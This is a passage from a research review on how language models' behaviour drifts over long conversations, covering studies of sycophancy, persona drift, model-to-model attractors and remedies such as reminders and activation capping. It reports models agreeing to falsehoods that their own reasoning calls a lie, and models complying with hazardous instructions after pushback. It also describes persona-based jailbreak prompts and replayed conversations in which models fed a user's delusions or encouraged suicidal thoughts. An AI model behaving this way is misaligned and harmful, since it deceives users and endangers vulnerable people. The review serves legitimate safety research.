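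Tang and colleagues found that some models gave up a correct position in their replies but kept it in their reasoning. This happened in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed where they could read the reasoning. At turn 12 of one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights use weight sensors, even though it had reasoned that agreeing would be a lie. It had planned to add a correction but left it out of the reply.

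Few real users would argue for 24 turns. Under briefer pressure, newer models give way less often than older ones. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes four-turn scenes, such as one in which a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. The oldest third of 38 models gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) reports the same trend among 60 models, but can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its capability.

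Giving way isn't always a failure. In one scene, a user who is leaving nursing school in the final semester to run an Etsy shop asks the model to be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way both times they played this scene, and seven of them did so in no other scene. *Conduct Under Pressure* discusses an example in which the model warned the user twice before offering warmth and said nothing false, as many people would with a friend.

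The setting also affects how easily a model gives way to pushback. *SayDo* (2026) tested whether models would follow hazardous instructions in chat and when controlling a robot. Models that first declined took the hazardous action after pushback in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when controlling the robot step by step. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in 2 of 220 robot episodes, but gave way to pushback in another 54. GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback. When models gave way, 74% of the time they did so after the user's first response, a simple reassurance.

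Companies also publish some results on longer conversations in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests, although it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a series of requests sooner than previous models did. These results compare new models with older ones, so they don't measure drift within a conversation.

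### Long coding sessions

A model's manner can change without anyone arguing with it. Lu and colleagues found little drift in short conversations about coding, unlike those about therapy or philosophy, but *ContextEcho* reports a change in much longer coding sessions. The study cut recordings of real sessions at various points and asked an unrelated question at each, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Each question went to a separate copy of the session, so one answer couldn't influence the next.

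Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that began by saying that the model has no personal preferences could score 3, while one that simply chose Python and explained why could score 0. The researchers also asked each question after meaningless filler text of the same length and with the same number of turns. The drift gap is

$$\text{drift gap} = \text{average score after filler} - \text{average score after the real session}$$

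The main comparison used five questions about coding and the model itself, asked at 12 points in a session with 1,242 user messages, though Kimi K2.6 was tested at only one point. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, so its drift gap was 0.83. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models.

Some kinds of answer changed much more than others. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about relationships, such as "Are we friends?", about 0.4 for questions about preferences and experiences, and only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" Answers to simple factual questions didn't change at all in 21 of the 22 models tested. The models still described what they were in nearly the same way, but they talked more as if they had tastes and feelings. *ContextEcho* doesn't test whether they also became more trusting.

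Llama 3.3 70B (−0.03), Claude Opus 4.1 (−0.05) and Command R7B (−0.15) barely drifted or moved slightly the other way. Llama stayed reserved, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session. Opus 4.1 gave personal answers in both cases, scoring 0.88 and 0.93, so it had little room to drift further. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model stayed reserved or that it wasn't very reserved to begin with.

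Tests in September 2026 found equally large differences among newer models. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. In a larger study of Claude Sonnet 5 over 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 in the main judge's scores and 0.037 in those of a five-judge panel. One panel judge's scores showed a small change in the opposite direction. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

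Another reason for caution with the 23-model comparison is that Claude wrote the assistant's side of the session. Models from other companies may have been copying Claude's style rather than drifting as they would in their own sessions.

### Why summarising the session didn't help

When a coding session gets too long for the context, the software replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction did not appear to bring back the model's usual manner. Over 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only −0.03, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no real change.

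The likely reason is that drift doesn't need a long history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step of the main session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. Text from a shuffled session or an unrelated one had about the same effect as the real session. The models seem to respond to being in the middle of real work, and they would still be in the middle of it after a summary followed by more work.

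Compaction isn't a lasting remedy for drift, but it could have reset the model's manner briefly. In the main session, the researchers took each "after" measurement 100 steps after the compaction. If drift can appear within 25 steps, it could have returned before they measured again.

*ContextEcho* proposes a different remedy, called an anchor, which is an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted between the session and the next question. It states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and gives an example of a bare, one-line answer. The anchor raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any fresh, orderly exchange produces part of the effect. Giving the anchor's instructions twice, before the session and again just before the question, raised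 the score slightly more than the anchor did, to 2.99. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the anchor still worked after 20 more turns.

The anchor is better understood as a new instruction than as a way of restoring the default. It states that the model has no preferences, and the test questions that follow are about its preferences. Opus 4.1 scored 2.77 with the anchor and 0.88 after filler, so the anchor made it more reserved than normal.

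The anchor can still be useful in practice. After the real session, four older Claude models typically gave answers two to eight times as long as normal when asked for only a single command, and the anchor cut much of the excess. Newer models often follow strict format instructions without it.

### Models talking to each other

When two models talk to each other, no user brings the conversation back to a task. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts an early example that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each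 copy responds with a slightly more positive tone than the other's, so a small bias grows with every turn.

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. They had models discuss 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, usually for 20 turns. The system prompts gave the two speakers opposing views. When copies of the same model talked to each other, the conversations began similarly across models but then diverged, with each model tending towards its own kind of ending. The pattern also appeared when the prompts assigned no views, so the debate roles can't fully explain it.

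Ko and Geiping compared the endings by turning the final replies into embeddings and subtracting the average for each topic. Their basin-separation score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the most similar other model, divided by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat a score above 1 as evidence that a model has its own region, or basin. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

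However, every model is bound to pass. The score can be rewritten as

$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{\text{spread of the nearest model} + (\text{distance between centres})^2}{\text{spread of the model itself}}$$

where spread is the average squared distance from a model's replies to their centre. Nothing in the fraction can be negative, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identical replies would score 2. Using the published spreads, the centre of Nemotron's replies is only a little over half as far from Gemini Flash's centre as Nemotron's own replies typically are from theirs. The same is true of Grok 4.1.

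A separate test gives better evidence that the models' endings differ. The final replies grouped by model more than random labels would predict, but the grouping was weak, scoring 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. For five of the eight models, the replies also varied more between topics at the end than at the beginning. The models seem to have characteristic endings, but these are broad, overlapping tendencies, much looser than the "spiritual bliss" pattern.

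Some differences between the models are easy to see in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 kept disagreeing more than the other models did. Most conversations became friendlier. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69, where 1 is full agreement, and the average rebuttal score fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

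When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself. The two partners rarely moved by the same amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 on a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does with its own copy and 1 means it ended where its partner usually does. Most of its partners moved further toward it than it moved toward them, and they also began to comment on the conversation more. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so it may move less with other models.

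A company whose help-desk model deals with callers' AI assistants would therefore need to test the model with several different assistants. A model that grows more agreeable over 20 turns might accept a claim about someone's identity that it would have questioned at the start, although these debates didn't test that.

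## Why do dispositions drift, and what keeps them in place?

Researchers have offered several explanations for drift, and most of them suggest a remedy. Testing the remedy also tests the explanation, but not strictly, because a remedy can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

### Fading attention

To write each word, a model draws on all the earlier text in its context, but not equally. It contains many components called attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in a head add up to 1, so new text can gain weight only if older text loses some. The share that goes to the system prompt is

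$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{t,i}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *w* is the weight of token *i* when the model writes token *t*. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of it once the context reached 1,000 tokens, and 2% at 10,000.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made the best-known case that this causes drift. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B, an older open model, talk to each other for eight turns under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". To test whether a copy still followed that prompt, they went back to each turn, replaced the other copy's message with a question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and ran the answer through a language detector. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions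 less and less as the turns went on. They also began to follow each other's instructions, which they could only have picked up from the other copy's messages.

Li and colleagues then measured the prompt's share of attention in one head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply after each new message from the user. If attention were spread evenly over the text, the share would have declined smoothly as the text grew, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the drop. They suggest that a model's own words stay close to the prompt in meaning, while a user's words can bring in something new.

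They also point out that their data show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and fading attention. By the eighth turn, the subject has changed and the model has seven of its own replies to imitate. Either could cause the drift, even if attention fades at the same time. The drift and attention measurements also came from models of different sizes.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to keep the total at 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20% and a share of 64% becomes 80%, so the increase is proportionally larger when the prompt has lost more attention. The method made Llama 2 70B follow its instructions more closely, but with some loss of general knowledge. For the same loss, it did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt.

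That result doesn't establish what causes the drift. More attention to an instruction should make a model follow it better whether or not attention had been fading. In fact, split-softmax performed best relative to repetition early in the conversation, when the prompt had lost little attention, and repetition did better later.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran a cleaner test on small models from the Pythia and Qwen families. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and compared the model's activations, so any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, the difference shrank quickly at first and then slowly, roughly in proportion to *t* raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. At a power of −0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each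 time *t* grows tenfold.

Xiang next increased the model's attention to the prompt by just enough to cancel the dilution, and the trace stopped fading, at least in models at an early stage of training. This is much better evidence of a cause than two declines that happen together, but it concerns activations, and Xiang's results for behaviour are less clear. In multi-turn conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the text improved instruction-following somewhat, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If dilution were the main reason for drift, the growing boost should have worked better. Xiang also found attention weights misleading, because heads often put a lot of weight on tokens that carry no information about the prompt.

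### When to remind a model, and what to say

Anyone can repeat a prompt to put it back in view, without access to the model's internals. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several ways of doing this with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. Four LLM judges scored each block of four messages for ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

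The reminders came in three versions. A short one told the model in two sentences to remember its persona, and a full one repeated the whole description. For the specific one, another model compared the latest scores for 18 symptoms with the starting scores and wrote a few sentences on what the student should do differently. Reminders appeared at three fixed points in some conversations, and in others whenever the total score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. Each reminder stayed in the context only for the student's next reply.

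| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | Triggered by drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered by drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific | Triggered by drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second scoring, when reminders could first have an effect. All the reminders helped, but none stopped the decline. Sending them only when the model drifted worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with the typical conversation triggering five short ones or four full ones, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Triggered reminders may have done no better because they come only after the model has already drifted.

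The 87% probably overstates how well the specific reminders work, because the judges scored the student on the same 18 symptoms that those reminders told the model to correct. The researchers tested the specific reminders only with triggered timing, and these gave the model new directions as well as reminding it of its persona. The results still suggest that a company should tell a drifting model what to change, not just that it has a persona.

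The results for the full description count against the idea that fading attention explains all of the drift. If it did, repeating the prompt immediately before a reply should bring the behaviour back. On the fixed schedule, the last reminder came just before the final stretch, yet the score for that stretch was 13.2, half of what it had been at the start. This test is imperfect because the reminder covered only one of the two student replies in that stretch. The score may also have fallen because the student had already described the day's mishaps and had fewer left to mention. The experiment can't separate this from drift, because it had no student without the persona to compare with at the same point.

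Temporary reminders disappear after one reply and take up no lasting space in the context, so they also avoid the problem Xu and Sheng had when they repeated a prompt at every turn. *ContextEcho*'s anchor likewise works by putting an instruction close to the reply.

### Movement away from the assistant character

Fading attention to a system prompt can't explain drift in a model without one. Lu and colleagues looked for another cause in the model's position on the Assistant Axis, a scale that runs from other characters to the model's usual assistant character.

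To build it, the researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An LLM judge identified the replies that fully played the role, and the researchers averaged only these and subtracted the result from normal behaviour. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

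A separate analysis suggests that the axis is more than a product of the subtraction. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it pointed in much the same direction as the axis, running from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as evaluators and consultants, with the normal assistant near the consultants' end. Part of the axis also seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers steered two models without post-training towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Other directions may work equally well, however. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct assistant direction.

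Lu and colleagues followed the models' positions along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models had no system prompt, and three stronger models took turns playing the user. Each pairing had 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Large departures typically followed messages that described the user's distress, asked for writing in a particular voice or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model where it was.

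### Does this kind of drift accumulate?

A model's steady movement over 15 turns may mostly reflect its response to each new user message, rather than an effect that builds up over the conversation. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position in its next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

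If each message pushed the model and the pushes added up, the latest message would predict the latest movement better than the total movement. The reverse is true, which fits a simpler account in which the latest message largely sets the model's position. If so, therapy conversations drift because the user's messages become more emotional, and a practical question should bring the model back.

In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model moved far from its usual character and gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After several of these, the model returned to its normal range, and it refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

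The figures don't rule out accumulation, though. An embedding captures a message's subject, and the models' average position differed greatly between subjects. Recognising a therapy conversation would therefore predict the position fairly well, even if the model had got there in small steps. Small steps would also be hard to detect among larger random movements between replies, which would keep the 10% figure low. The figure would be low even for a model that retained nothing from its previous position, because the change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. A more direct test would be to place the same message after two turns and after 14 turns of the same conversation.

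Earlier turns can affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. In another experiment, the first turn had a model play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, and the second contained a harmful request. The further the model was from the assistant end in its first reply, the more often it complied in its second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance didn't fully predict compliance, since models complied more when playing a demon than an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

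### Capping the activations

If leaving the assistant character causes harmful replies, preventing the departure should prevent the replies. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes a model's activations *h* at chosen layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activations onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1, the projection is 2 and τ is 5. The minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activations stay the same.

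The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, then tested both models on 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by assigning a persona. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly half). Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely changed, and a few rose slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and the floor by trying many combinations on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

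They also replayed a few long conversations with the same user messages. Without capping, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and Llama had come to encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen answered with reasonable caution and Llama recognised the user's distress.

This is stronger causal evidence than split-softmax provides, because capping changes only activations below the floor. But the floor was near the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping must also have altered many replies that hadn't drifted. The 60% figure comes from prompts that assigned a harmful persona at the start, and the evidence about gradual drift comes from a handful of conversations. All the models were mid-sized open models without step-by-step reasoning, and language models played most of the users.

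Capping also doesn't correct every unwanted disposition. It failed to remove the distrust that Kumar and colleagues had trained into Qwen, and it wouldn't necessarily keep a help-desk model wary. A wary assistant and a trusting one may be equally close to the usual assistant character, in which case the model could move from one to the other without reaching the floor.

### Dependence on earlier replies

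A model reads its own earlier replies as part of the context, so one poor reply can affect many later ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small models, using conversations in which the user either supplied the facts of a problem over several turns or gave wrong facts first and then corrected them.

GPT-4o compared each final answer with the reply before it and usually found very similar reasoning. The similarity was about as strong when the final answer was wrong as when it was right, so the models kept bad reasoning as well as good. Chen and colleagues also collected wrong answers to problems the models could usually solve when given all the facts at once. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of these errors to earlier replies.

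Their remedy uses the model's single-turn behaviour as an anchor. During training, the model receives a reward for its last reply in a conversation:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + c \, R_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first part is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is a small constant. The second part, the anchor reward, measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply if the user had given all the correct information in one message. It is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the anchor reward is its cube root, about 0.71.

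Training raised Qwen3-4B's average score on three multi-turn tests from 65% to 78% and Llama 3.2 3B's from 40% to 50%. The models trained only on mathematics but also improved at programming. Most of the gain didn't depend on the anchor, though. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, achieved between 60% and 88% of the improvement in the four models tested. The anchor may be more useful where answers can't be checked automatically. Without any reward for correctness, the anchor worked nearly as well as the full method.

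The method would carry over fairly naturally to a disposition such as trust, even though trust, unlike these tasks, usually has no right answer. A company could train its help-desk model to treat a request at turn 40 as it would treat the same request in a first message. That first message would have to include any evidence the user had supplied by turn 40, such as a valid staff number. Otherwise, the training would teach the model to ignore good reasons for trusting someone. Training a model on its own long conversations, as Xu and colleagues did with book characters, addresses the same problem by showing the model how to recover from its own lapses.

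### How much do earlier replies matter?

The 70% to 90% figure depends on GPT-4o's judgment of what went wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how earlier replies affected five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on problems that the user revealed piece by piece. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again.

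Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original gave almost the same improvement, so the shorter history didn't explain the gain.

Erasing a model's replies also removes useful work, so a small average effect can hide large effects in both directions. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with a single message, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This somewhat overstates the benefit of editing, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and some reruns would have improved by chance. With Qwen3-14B, they also reran conversations without edits and found that editing helped more than rerunning alone. Most replacements made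 no difference, so the damage seems to come from particular replies rather than from the model rereading its own replies in general.

Other experiments also find that a model's own earlier replies cause part of the problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, models often did about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing those replies recovered some of the loss in multi-turn mathematics. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting earlier replies raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but restating the question in the last turn helped about as much (1.6 to 11.7 points), so earlier replies can't be the only problem.

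None of these experiments measured character or trust. Earlier replies may matter more there, because the model can copy their manner as well as reuse their facts. Earlier replies can also hold a disposition in place. Paul, the assistant whose software lost its persona prompt, stayed in character when the conversation was full of references to who he was. Deleting a persona's earlier replies could therefore make the model lose the persona faster.

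### Context as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a more general account. A model starts with a prior, a probability for each way it might behave, and the text in its context acts as evidence that updates this probability. If *p* is the probability of behaving like a certain character, their equation is

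$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log odds, which is zero when *p* is 50%. On the right, *b* is the starting value, *N* is the number of examples of the character's behaviour in the context, and *m* is the strength of any steering. The researchers fit *a*, *b*, γ and α to each model's answers. Because 1 − α is less than 1, each example has less effect than the one before.

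In a hypothetical case where *b* is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, the model behaves like the character 2% of the time with no examples, 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Its behaviour hardly changes at first, then changes quickly, then levels off. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 9. A small change in the prior can therefore make a large difference to how long a disposition lasts.

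Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it up to 128 examples answered as a narcissist or a psychopath would, then asked whether it would say certain statements. The equation predicted the model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. Two other small models gave similar results. The fit is impressive, but the questions allowed only "yes" or "no", and all the examples pointed the same way. An ordinary conversation is much less consistent, and its parts aren't labeled as evidence.

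The account nevertheless suggests why a prompted disposition might fade while its prompt is still in the context. The prompt is strong evidence for the persona, but each ordinary, helpful exchange afterwards is weak evidence for the usual assistant, and enough of them can outweigh the prompt. Fine-tuning might act more like a change in the prior, so it would take more contrary evidence to change a fine-tuned disposition. This point about fine-tuning is speculation, because Bigelow and colleagues compared examples with steering, not fine-tuning.

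### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they compared a small model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that had kept to the user's goal. The difference is a number *D*, which is zero if the probabilities match. They then asked how the change in *D* depended on its current value:

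$$D_{t+1} - D_t = c + s D_t + \text{noise}$$

If the slope *s* is negative, divergence tends to move toward *D* = −*c*/*s*, shrinking when it is above that level and growing when it is below. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. For Llama 3.1 70B, *c* was 15.5 and *s* was −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8.

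Dongre and colleagues describe the negative slope as a restoring force, but random noise around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, would also produce a slope near −1. After an unusually high value of *D*, the next will probably be lower because most values are. With such noise, the equation would explain about half of the variation in the changes, and for Llama 3.1 70B it explained 49%. The result shows that the model fluctuated around a level over eight turns, but gives no evidence that anything pulled it back.

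Their evidence about reminders is mixed. Restating the goal lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it for the 70B version from 14.8 to 15.7. In a second task, where the models played customers with goals such as changing a flight, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's scores for all three models.

Whether drift levels off also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the personas of students with ADHD were still losing symptoms at the end of 28 messages. Their score could not fall below zero, so it had to level off eventually, but only after most of the persona had gone. Levelling off is therefore reassuring only if enough of the disposition remains.

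### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions in a few situations. If length alone diluted a prompt, two conversations with the same amount of text should weaken it equally. But in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, requests for help weakened the characters more than interviews of the same length. The Assistant Axis predicts this difference, since practical requests draw models towards their usual character. The evidence account predicts it too, since each ordinary answer is a sign that the model is an ordinary assistant. Fading attention could still explain the difference if the drop that Li and colleagues saw after each user message depends on what the user wrote.

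Xu and colleagues' book characters drifted even though they were fine-tuned into the models' weights, which suggests that fading attention to the prompt isn't the only cause of drift. The prompt still held a short summary of the character, so fading attention might explain some of the loss, but it probably doesn't explain the large differences between training methods.

The evidence account also predicts that a disposition will hold for some time and then change quite suddenly, while dilution should weaken it gradually. Published averages can't show which happens, because averaging can hide sudden changes.

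So far, the evidence account fits the widest range of findings, including the effect of a conversation's subject and the fact that a model's own replies can preserve or weaken a character. It is also the easiest account to fit after the fact, because a researcher can usually find some text in a conversation to count as evidence. Fading attention is the best-supported description of what happens to a prompt inside a model, but it is less well supported as the main cause of changed behaviour. The Assistant Axis best explains why a model with no instructions behaves differently with a distressed user than with a programmer.

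A researcher could separate these causes by taking a conversation in which the wary help-desk model has stopped asking for proof by turn 40, and rerunning the final request with one change at a time. One change would be to replace everything before that request with filler of the same length. If the model still didn't ask for proof, dilution would be enough to explain the lapse. Replacing only the model's replies with "Acknowledged" would show how much it was copying itself. Adding a practical question just before the request would show whether the latest message matters more than everything before it.
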